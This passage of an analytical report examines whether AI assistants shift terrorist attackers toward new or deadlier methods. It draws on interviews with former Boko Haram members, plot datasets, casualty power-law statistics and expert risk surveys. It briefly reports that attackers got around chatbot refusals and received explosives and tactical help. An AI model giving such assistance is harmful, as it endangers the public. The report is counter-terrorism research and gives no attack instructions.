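Some of the vehicle attacks probably replaced attacks by other methods. The cell behind the Barcelona attack turned to vehicles as an easier fallback after the explosives it had been preparing for a more ambitious attack blew up by accident. Many of the lone attackers might otherwise have used a knife or done nothing, and there is no count of how many fall into each group.

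Hijacking spread by example too. Before 1973, hijackings worldwide became more frequent after several succeeded close together. In the United States, 17 people tried and failed to copy the first hijacker to escape by parachute. Ideas can also lose their appeal when people learn more. Landes notes that the share of American hijackers heading for Cuba had fallen to 25% by 1972, as news spread of how Cuba treated them.

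### Drones and the spread of know-how

Commercial drones made a capability once limited to armed forces available to buy. Islamic State began using them in Iraq and Syria without help from any state. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* draws on research that found the group using them for attacks, observation and propaganda, often alongside other weapons. Drones therefore complemented its older methods, which makes their separate contribution to the death toll hard to measure.

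Buying a drone was only the first step toward using it effectively. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in how violent groups adopt a technology. Early experiments often go badly. The group and the manufacturers then make improvements, effective use rises sharply, and finally governments develop countermeasures and each side adapts to the other. They add that innovation in jihadist groups often starts with fighters and supporters trying something out, and that official propaganda recommends it only after it has worked.

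Islamic State made its vehicle bombs more lethal through repeated trial and error in the mid-2010s. Toward the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, their quality and lethality fell, even though the group still had every reason to use them. The main cause was that so many of its skilled engineers had died, taking much of its tacit knowledge with them. This kind of skill spreads slowly and can be lost, while news coverage can spread an idea in a day.

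Organisations at war also tend to add methods to those they already use. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) compared terrorist attacks with conventional fighting in civil wars and found rebels using more terrorism within ongoing wars. If terrorism were replacing warfare, it should have grown mainly outside civil wars or in place of battles. The Tamil Tigers, for example, fought a conventional campaign in the north of Sri Lanka while bombing the capital, which forced the government to divide its forces.

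### How much of this applies to AI?

In almost all the measured cases, one method became harder or more expensive while the others stayed the same, which gave attackers a reason to switch. AI could make many methods easier or less expensive at once, which would give attackers much less reason to switch and more reason to do what they already had in mind. Enders argues that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits because protecting one kind of target encourages attackers to choose another, while cutting their resources thwarts all forms of attack. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser that improves planning in general should increase attacks overall more than it shifts attackers between methods.

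Making an attack easier may not have exactly the opposite effect of making it harder. A metal detector affects everyone who tries to carry a weapon onto an aircraft, while a chatbot affects only people who ask it for help and act on the answer. The response when an attack becomes easier could therefore be weaker and slower than when it becomes harder, especially among people who had never considered an attack.

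Most of these changes affected the risk of capture or what attackers could obtain. Manuals changed only what attackers knew, so they are the closest precedent for AI, and their effect on the number of attacks was too small to stand out. That is a reason to doubt predictions of a sudden surge, but AI could have a larger effect because, unlike manuals, it can answer questions.

AI might also weaken one restraint on displacement, the effort of learning an unfamiliar method. If it helped attackers learn faster, more alternatives would become practical. Security measures that protect one type of target might then prevent fewer attacks in total than they did in the past, though nobody has tested this yet.

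The vehicle attacks suggest that AI could also increase attacks through imitation. If attackers copy conspicuous successes, a single widely reported attack in which AI had plainly helped could lead others to try the same thing, though many of them might get little benefit from the AI itself.

None of these precedents involved a catastrophic method becoming easier. The attackers who switched moved among hostage-taking, assassination, bombs and vehicles. The record therefore supports growth better than diversion, and offers almost no guidance on escalation. Broekaert and Clarke judge that AI makes the worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the likelier ones, such as propaganda and operational planning, although small efficiency gains can add up to large effects. They base this on how Islamic State took up earlier technologies over several years. That history is a weaker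 guide to lone individuals, who have no organisation to learn from failed experiments and usually attack only once.

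## What have attackers used AI for so far?

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, called the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" in the absence of more evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. Much more evidence is now public, mainly from interviews with former insurgents in Nigeria, an analysis of twelve plots, and a running count of public cases. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, dates terrorists' use of AI in attack planning to at least 2023.

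### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published at Cambridge University in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and its rival JAS. Some were mid-level commanders or technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) she says this made people willing to talk.

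Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) places them in the year before publication, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) places them in 2025 and 2026. France 24 says the last was in mid-2025. Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, but it may have confused the interview dates with the period the interviews covered.

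The accounts agree more about the period the study covers. It looks at AI use from 2023 through 2024, and one person could speak about 2025, according to the AFP report in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The findings mostly concern chatbots that are now about two years old. Today's models are more capable, but their developers say the safeguards are also better, so current use could be either more or less effective than it was then.

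Former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek at every stage of an operation. They asked about captured weapons, explosives and plans beforehand, sought tactical advice during attacks, and reviewed what had gone wrong afterward. Some requests were for general information that any user might want, but others were about subjects that safeguards are meant to block. Trained users often got around refusals.

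Both factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, began training selected commanders around 2023, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions to commanders or the AI teams.

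A dedicated team may make some knowledge harder to lose. A faction that loses a specialist, as Islamic State lost its bomb engineers, can ask a chatbot the questions it would have asked the specialist. It should then recover the written part of that knowledge faster, but not the practical skill.

The training also suggests how AI use could spread. Juelich says that AI know-how is moving between armed groups through the channels that have long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. He infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Islamic State has circulated its own guide to AI tools and provides training in person, which makes the inference more plausible. Kempkey and colleagues treat AI-assisted planning and the transfer of capability out of conflict zones as separate routes to catastrophic terrorism, but the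 Nigerian evidence suggests that the two can reinforce each other.

Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives, better-coordinated attacks and fewer losses among their own fighters. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In this account, AI made it easier to acquire the knowledge by making learning less dangerous. AI also introduced the group to new types of explosive device, according to the AFP report.

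Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviewees could probably tell that explosions had become bigger, but it would have been much harder to tell why, because the group also gained foreign trainers and equipment and more combat experience during the same period. Some of their accounts may also have been second-hand, because few members could use AI directly.

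Her report, as quoted by ASIS International, concludes that modest gains at several stages can together allow complex operations that no single gain would. This matches the model in which an attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage. But this argument does not measure how much Boko Haram gained.

The study is still hard to dismiss. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Members of two rival factions also described the same broad pattern, so it does not depend on any single boast. But the group may not be typical, because Juelich's report describes it as one of the most adaptable violent groups in the world.

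Some former Boko Haram members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has remained conventional. Their openness is a reason to watch for escalation, but it is much weaker evidence than a plan, a purchase or an experiment. Former members' views may also differ from those of the leaders, who have to consider local support and the likely military response. The finding is more worrying because Boko Haram got its AI training through its allies, and studies by Asal and colleagues found that organisations with more alliances were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons.

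### Counts of plots and public cases

Researchers have less detail about attackers elsewhere but can draw on police statements and court records. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a study from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots supported by AI chatbots. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova focus on Europe and North America and on operational use rather than propaganda, and compare the plots with experts' predictions about how terrorists might misuse AI. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in the two regions since the beginning of 2025.

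A dataset that includes only plots involving AI can show what attackers used it for, but not whether they did better than other attackers or whether AI changed their choice of weapon. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how common any particular use is. ICCT's brief account of the Cambridge study somewhat overstates the evidence. It says terrorists can easily bypass all the chatbots' guardrails, but Juelich wrote that users had circumvented "some safeguards", and she did not test the latest ones.

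Clara Broekaert and a co-author, Webber, found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly during 2025. Their article, republished by Small Wars Journal, describes attackers using AI to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. The rise probably reflects real growth in AI use by attackers, but it doesn't mean that attacks became more common, because any technology that becomes part of everyday life will turn up in more criminal investigations. In a hypothetical case with 100 plots a year, if the share of plotters who use a chatbot rises from 5% to 20% because chatbots have become more popular, the number of AI-linked plots quadruples while the total stays at 100.

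Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their services, maintains the widest count, which covers terrorism, violent extremism and other mass violence. In July, it included more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report, gave the same rounded figures in November. The tracker may not have grown, or the rounding may hide a few additions.

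The total counts deaths linked to attackers who used AI, whether or not AI caused them. An attacker who asked a chatbot a few questions and would have killed as many people without it can add as many deaths to the total as one who depended on its help. The total is therefore closer to an upper limit on the deaths AI caused in these cases, although it misses every case that never became public.

If the totals were exactly 30 cases and 70 deaths, the average would be about 2.3 deaths per case, close to the 2.14 deaths per attack that Tin and colleagues found for terrorism between 1970 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the tracker includes foiled plots and mass violence other than terrorism, but it provides no evidence that attackers who use AI are unusually deadly. Even a single attack that caused all 70 deaths would fall within the moderate-harm range.

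The tracker also covers only a small part of terrorism. Its roughly 30 cases, collected over several years, equal about 1% of the 2,944 incidents that the Global Terrorism Index recorded in 2025 alone. If one insurgency uses AI as routinely as Juelich's interviewees say, most AI-assisted attacks may happen in war zones, where police and journalists rarely learn what was on an attacker's phone.

### Weapons in the individual cases

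In January 2025, an American soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He was the only person to die. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful activity. If so, AI may have saved him time without giving him knowledge he couldn't otherwise have found.

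An explosion in Delhi in November 2025 killed more than ten people. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). This is a stronger link than a suspect merely having an account, but it does not show that ChatGPT's answers improved the bomb.

Eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier and had not told the police, which became the main controversy about the case. The block shows that the attacker had used ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence about whether the chatbot made the shooting easier, because blocking depends on what a user appears to want, not on how much the user learned.

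| Case | Weapon | Alleged role of AI | Deaths | Did the choice of method come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, England, 2021 | Crossbow | Conversations about the plan with a chatbot companion | None | Unclear |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Explosives | Help with the device | The attacker | Probably |
| Delhi, 2025 | Explosives | Research into bomb-making | More than ten | Probably |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Firearms | Contribution unclear | Eight | Unclear |
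| Montreal, 2026 | Not disclosed | Possible help with planning | None | Unclear |
| Boko Haram, from 2023 | Mainly firearms and explosives | Help with weapons, planning and reviews | No count | Yes |

In the Windsor case, a man with a crossbow intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed his plan with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend. If the chatbot contributed, it strengthened his resolve rather than adding to his knowledge. In the Montreal case, police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning an extremist attack and have released few details.

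The evidence that attackers chose their methods before turning to AI is strongest for Boko Haram. Its insurgency began in 2009, and it had been using guns and bombs for more than a decade when its AI training started. In Las Vegas and Delhi, the reported questions were about explosives, which suggests that the attackers had already chosen that type of weapon. But a few reported questions are weak evidence, because investigators tend to publicise the most incriminating ones, and an attacker might have asked about other methods first.

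Attackers' own statements can also mislead. According to another GNET analysis, a person who put a homemade explosive on New York subway tracks claimed to have "used AI" in making it. That could mean anything from asking one question to getting continuous guidance. AI's specific effect is difficult to determine in any of the cases reviewed, according to the same analysis.

### Chemical and biological weapons

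None of the cases in the table involved a chemical or biological weapon. The closest evidence is that some former Boko Haram members expressed openness to such weapons, but they did not describe a plot. Most of what researchers know about AI and these weapons concerns models' abilities and how volunteers perform in uplift trials. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that research had concentrated on what models can do in theory, with very little evidence about what terrorists do with them.

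Finding no such case among a few dozen would be weak evidence about AI's effect on weapon choice. CBRN weapons accounted for about 0.2% of the attacks that Tin and colleagues counted. If attackers who use AI chose these weapons at the same rate, a random set of 30 attacks would include no CBRN attacks about 94% of the time. At ten times that rate, it would still include none about 55% of the time. A tracker of this size could therefore miss a large change in weapon choice.

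Attempts at catastrophic attacks are rarer still, since most CBRN plots are small. Suppose that without AI there would be one serious catastrophic attempt every ten years on average, and that AI doubles the rate to one every five years. The chance of seeing no attempt in three years is about 74% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Three years without an attempt would therefore be only about 1.35 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it had doubled the rate. These rates are invented, but a few years without an attempt would be much the same kind of weak evidence for any event this rare.

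A lack of public cases could also mean that AI companies' safeguards are working, or that governments keep such plots secret for longer than they would a failed bombing. In either situation, there would be no public cases even if some people had sought this kind of help.

### The sceptics' reading

Andrew Glazzard and his co-authors gave the fullest sceptical account in May 2026, two months before the Cambridge study appeared. They found no clear route from a chatbot to a new kind of attack. They pointed out that terrorists could already study targets and methods online, and that a chatbot's answers may be wrong.

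They also noted how little research existed on the subject. A systematic review had found 28 studies of terrorism and AI, and only one discussed how better access to information benefits terrorists, and only in passing. They cited unpublished work by the jihadism researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it.

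The Nigerian interviews contradict Hegghammer's observation, at least for one large jihadist movement. They also weaken the argument from poor internet access. Glazzard and his co-authors pointed out that only 13% of people in Chad, part of the region where Boko Haram operates, were online in 2025. But that share matters less than it seems, because a faction can serve thousands of fighters through one online team.

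The study is much weaker evidence against the sceptics' central claim that AI has not fundamentally changed what terrorists can do. Better explosives and better-planned raids are improvements in what Boko Haram already did. According to Juelich, chatbots differ from earlier online sources because they give step-by-step instructions and can answer specific questions. That makes learning easier, but it is compatible with the sceptics' view that AI makes terrorists more efficient.

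CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with terrorists relying on commercial and open-source tools rather than frontier systems of their own. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorist groups use AI more for practical support than for futuristic weapons, which also fits Juelich's evidence. Hersman thinks this support can still remove obstacles that have long complicated attacks.

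Part of the dispute is about how large an effect has to be to count. A technology can cause many deaths without transforming terrorism if it slightly improves an organisation that attacks often. Suppose an insurgency kills 500 people a year and AI makes it 10% deadlier. The 50 extra deaths each year would come close to the entire toll in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, even if no attack looked new. The insurgency figures are again invented, and no published estimate shows how much deadlier AI has made any group.

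### Which kind of shift does the record fit?

The record best fits growth in attackers' competence, since they have mostly used AI to improve methods they already had. It is unclear whether AI has also increased the number of moderate-harm attacks, because counts of AI-linked cases rise whenever ordinary chatbot use does.

Public cases could understate or overstate how much AI helps attackers. Plotters who use AI carelessly may be especially likely to appear in these cases, because a chatbot conversation can alert a company or give prosecutors evidence. Attackers who run an open model on their own computer leave no record with a company, and those with better security may never appear. If careful attackers are also more capable, public cases would understate how much AI can help. But officials and journalists have reason to mention a chatbot whenever they find one, even if it made no difference.

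None of the cases shows escalation, and none clearly shows diversion. A diverted attacker would probably ask about a catastrophic method first, then move to an easier one after a refusal or a discouraging answer. A public account that began with the final choice of weapon would leave out those earlier questions.

Complete conversations could reveal that order of events, but few become public. Hersman says that AI companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers may learn things through interviews, but nobody has a safe way to combine this information. Until someone does, diversion could be common and still go unnoticed, because the people diverted would look like attackers who had wanted a gun or a bomb all along.

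## Does most of the expected harm come from frequent attacks or rare extremes?

A little over 70 people have died in the public cases where attackers used AI. That total is a poor guide to long-run harm, because one rare attack can kill more people than hundreds of ordinary ones, and a few years of records will usually not include such an attack. The share of expected harm that comes from rare attacks depends on how quickly attacks become less frequent as they become deadlier.

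### Heavy tails and power laws

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the total. Human height does not have a heavy tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) imagine a United States where height has a heavy tail but roughly the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

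The best-known pattern of this kind is the power law:

chance of an event of size x ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer with size. When α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 10 people are about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 100, which are about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. This ratio is the same at every scale, so the curve has no cutoff between ordinary and extraordinary attacks. Real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum size, which researchers have to estimate.

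### The record since 1968

Clauset and his co-authors found this pattern in deaths from terrorist attacks. The 9,101 deadly events they studied killed 4.35 people each on average, with a standard deviation more than seven times as large. The New York attack of 11 September 2001, which the database lists as a separate event, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11, 2001 was a statistical outlier (*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*). They used 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed ten or more people. A power law with an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 fitted those 994 well. They then removed the New York attack, refitted the power law to the rest, and calculated how likely the period was to produce at least one event as large.

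In a simplified version of the calculation, the fitted curve gives an event that kills at least ten people a chance of (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749. Over 994 such events, the chance of at least one that large is about 32%. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard repeated the exercise on 10,000 randomly resampled versions of the data and got 30%. When they also let the minimum size vary, they got 35%, with a 90% confidence interval of 18% to 67%.

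The log-normal and the stretched exponential fitted the data about as well as the power law. Both resemble a power law over part of their range but eventually fall faster, and they gave chances of 11% and 19%. Clauset and Woodard therefore put the chance at 11 to 35% and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. When they repeated the power-law analysis with the Global Terrorism Database, the estimate was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

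The pattern also held within each type of weapon, though the exponents differed. The exponents in the table come from the 2007 study and cover deaths and injuries combined, while the chances come from the 2013 study and cover only deaths.

| Weapon | Exponent (deaths plus injuries) | Chance of an event with 2,749 or more deaths, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 2.5 | 37% |
| Fire | 1.9 | 14% |
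| Firearms | 2.4 | 12% |
| Other or unknown | 2.2 | 6% |
| Chemical or biological | 1.5 | 2% |
| Knives | 2.6 | 1% |

Chemical and biological weapons have the heaviest tail but one of the lowest chances, because attackers so rarely use them. Their exponent of 1.5 rests on only 19 events, and Clauset and his co-authors say the casualty figure for the largest, the Tokyo subway attack, is too high. The high figure for explosives mostly reflects how common bombings are. The pattern is also less universal than the table suggests, since Clauset and Wiegel (2009) note in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that it does not hold within separate regions or tactics.

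### Where the deaths fall

The exponent determines how deaths divide between small and large attacks. With an exponent of 2.4, the number of events of size x or more falls in proportion to x^(−1.4). Larger events kill more people each, so their share of deaths falls more slowly:

share of deaths from events of size x or more = (x ÷ 10)^(−0.4)

Among events that kill at least ten people, those that kill 100 or more make up about 4% of events and cause about 40% of the deaths. Those that kill 1,000 or more make up about 0.16% of events and cause about 16% of the deaths. A small change in the power-law exponent would change these shares substantially.

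| Exponent | Deaths from events of 100 or more | Deaths from events of 1,000 or more | Half of deaths come from events at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 50% | 25% | 101 |
| 2.4 | 40% | 16% | 57 |
| 2.5 | 32% | 10% | 40 |

Including attacks that kill fewer than ten people further lowers the share of deaths caused by extreme events. Under the curve, events that kill ten or more people average about 35 deaths, so the 994 such events would cause roughly 35,000 deaths. If we assume the other 12,280 events killed two people each, they would add about 24,600 deaths, and events that kill 1,000 or more would cause about 9% of the total. On this evidence, moderate-harm attacks cause most terrorism deaths, although the deadlier ones among them account for a far larger share of deaths than of attacks.

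The balance would reverse if the exponent were 2 or lower. Suppose we sort events into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on. With an exponent of 2.4, each band has about 4% as many events as the one below it, but those events are ten times as deadly, so it has about 40% as many deaths. With an exponent of 2, every band has the same number of deaths. Below 2, each band has more deaths than the one below it, so the largest possible events dominate the total, and the average number of deaths per event is infinite unless something limits the size of events.

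An exponent of 2.4 gives a finite average but an infinite variance, because the variance is finite only when the exponent exceeds 3. The average over any few years therefore varies widely, and a period without a very large attack usually understates the long-run danger. International attacks from before 1998, which make up only 12% of the events in the database, have an exponent of about 1.9, so most of their expected harm would come from the extremes.

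### Disputes over the tail

Clauset and Woodard's study appeared with six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several argued that the study overstated the chance of a very large attack.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. Using all 853 events with more than ten deaths, they estimated about a 9% chance of an attack as large as the one in New York on 11 September. The estimate fell to 1% when they used only events with more than 50 deaths, and to almost zero when they used only those with more than 100. They doubted that all 853 events were comparable to 11 September, and compared the problem to predicting tropical storms from data on thunderstorms.

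Their counts also allow a simple check of the power law. Among 994 events, the curve predicts about 104 with 50 or more deaths, 40 with 100 or more, and 1.6 with 1,000 or more. With the New York attack added back, the actual counts are about 103, 34 and 1. The shortfalls are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction the critics suspected.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem among bombings. The power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly, and using a curve that bends at 80 deaths lowered the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as 11 September from 37% to about 4%. He also questioned whether an attack with knives or guns could ever kill 10,000 people. A power law has no upper limit, and it gives a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks would kill more than about 12,000. If no attack could kill more than 10,000, attacks that kill 1,000 or more would cause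 about 10% of the deaths from attacks that kill ten or more, compared with 16% with no limit.

Other replies were about the method. Gill (2013) doubted that attacks over 40 years could count as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, since terrorism had declined in Western Europe while growing elsewhere. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data with a known true chance. In two of six set-ups, its 90% intervals contained that chance only 64% and 71% of the time.

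In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argued that flexible curves fitted to a few dozen events are more likely to fit random variation. They preferred the power law partly because researchers had proposed plausible mechanisms that would produce it. But neither argument shows that the power law holds for attacks far larger than those in the data.

Clauset and Woodard also estimated that, if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, there was a 19 to 46% chance of another attack as large as the September 11 attack in New York between 2012 and 2021. No single attack of that size took place. Their forecast gave that outcome a 54 to 81% chance, so it barely supports their critics.

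The dispute over the power law matters less for the division of deaths than it might seem, because most of the objections imply fewer very large attacks than the power law does. Moderate-harm attacks would then account for an even larger share of deaths.

### More attacks or deadlier attacks

AI could raise deaths by making attacks more frequent or by making them deadlier. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) studied the attacks of 910 organisations from 1968 to 2008 and found that when groups killed more people, it was mostly because they attacked more often. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th, and 21 days after its 25th. They argue that groups speed up because attacks bring recruits, who form new cells and attack in parallel.

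Individual attacks by larger or more experienced groups were no more severe, and an attack by a small group was as likely to be very deadly as one by a large group. This suggests that an organisation's accumulated know-how does little to make its typical attack deadlier, although experience is only a rough proxy for knowledge, which the study could not measure directly.

If AI follows the same pattern, growth in ordinary attacks would also bring more extreme ones. A 10% rise in the number of attacks, with the exponent unchanged, would raise expected deaths by 10% in every size band. Clauset and Woodard's forecast shows the same link. The chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September within ten years fell to between 4 and 12% with about 400 deadly attacks a year.

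Lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.3 would raise the average death toll of events that kill ten or more people from about 35 to 43. This would add as many deaths as a 24% rise in the number of attacks, but more than half of the added deaths would come from events that kill more than 1,000 people.

One of the proposed mechanisms suggests how AI might cause such a fall. Clauset and Wiegel describe a model in which attackers who plan for longer can do more damage, but also give the authorities more time to stop them. If potential deaths grow with planning time at a steady rate a, and the chance of a plot surviving falls at a steady rate b, the attacks that take place follow a power law with

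α = 1 + b ÷ a

An exponent of 2.4 means that b is 1.4 times a. Suppose AI raised a by 10%, an invented figure, without affecting detection. The exponent would fall to about 2.27, and attacks that kill 1,000 or more people would cause about 28% of the deaths from attacks that kill ten or more, up from 16%. If chat records instead made plotters easier to catch, b would rise and large attacks would become rarer. Nobody has measured either rate. Clauset and Wiegel also study a rival model, in which cells merge and break up, that gives an exponent of 2.5.

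A change of this kind would take years to notice. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about 165 would kill ten or more people, and an exponent estimated from 165 events has a sampling error of about 0.1. A fall from 2.4 to 2.3 would therefore be no larger than the sampling error in a single year's data.

### What past attacks cannot price

All of these estimates assume that future attacks will resemble past ones. White (2013) illustrated the problem with the example of presidential assassinations in the United States. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected none in the next 40 years. There were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who projected the previous 40 years forward would have expected about five in the 20th century, but there was only one.

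The problem is worse for a weapon that nobody has yet used successfully, such as an engineered pandemic. Unlike a bomb, whose harm ends with the explosion, a contagious disease can keep spreading without further action by the attacker. The record of bombings and shootings contains no information about that spread.

If we extend the terrorism curve anyway, with 165 events of ten or more deaths each year and an exponent of 2.4, the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people is about 1 in 1.5 million. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher has to believe that such an attack would come from a different process, and needs evidence about that process.

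Natural epidemics offer some evidence about how much harm contagion can do. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analysed epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that death tolls have an extremely heavy tail. In the convention used here, the exponent is below 2, so the theoretical average is infinite. After adjusting for the fact that an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, they described the risk as "large yet finite". Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that nobody should manage pandemic risk on the basis of an expected average.

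Corral reanalysed the same data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). For epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, he estimated a power-law exponent of 1.34, but a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fitted about as well. In a later paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he again found the evidence for a power law inconclusive.

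If the exponent of 1.34 is right and deaths are capped at eight billion, epidemics that kill more than ten million make up about 13% of those above 33,000 deaths but cause about 99% of the expected deaths, which is the opposite of the pattern for terrorism. A log-normal curve would give the largest epidemics a smaller share. Neither curve measures how likely an attacker is to start an epidemic, and an altered or deliberately released pathogen might not behave like those in the historical record.

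### A break-even calculation

We can't estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack from the historical record, but we can calculate how much AI would have to raise it to add as much expected harm as a rise in ordinary attacks. Suppose AI caused 500 extra deaths a year through moderate-harm attacks, an invented figure equal to about 9% of the 5,582 terrorism deaths recorded in 2025. AI would add the same expected harm if it raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by 1 in 20,000 (500 ÷ 10,000,000).

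| Deaths in the catastrophic attack | Added yearly chance that equals 500 deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |

If the annual chance of a catastrophic attack rose by 1 in 20,000, the chance of an additional attack over a century would be only about 0.5%. The historical record would therefore almost certainly not reveal the increase, so comparing the expected harm from frequent attacks and rare extremes depends on expert judgement.

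*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Its 272 experts rated the risks in which they had expertise. On average, they gave a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%) that the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective measures, their average estimate fell to 12%.

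A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, but that covers more than terrorist attacks that kill a million people. The category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and harm could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage. Even so, if only about one in 90 of the catastrophes the experts had in mind were an attack that killed a million people, expected deaths from such attacks would match the 500 deaths a year.

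There are reasons to discount the experts' estimates. Survey respondents gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with new safeguards, a pattern that may partly reflect how people answer such questions. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that biases may inflate the estimates and describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

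The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% in 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

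An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, even if every epidemic killed only 100,000 people. That is more than twice the 500 in the example. The condition has also been met, since OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in a test in April 2025, years before most of the experts expected it.

But people's forecasts do not always move as much as their conditional answers imply. In a later survey run alongside the 153-person laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028. Their median was also 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after the trial. They thought it would be 1.3% if a repeat of the trial found that half the participants with AI could complete the core tasks. The questions covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and counted events that caused either 100,000 deaths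 or $1 trillion in damage, so the implied chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is lower than these figures.

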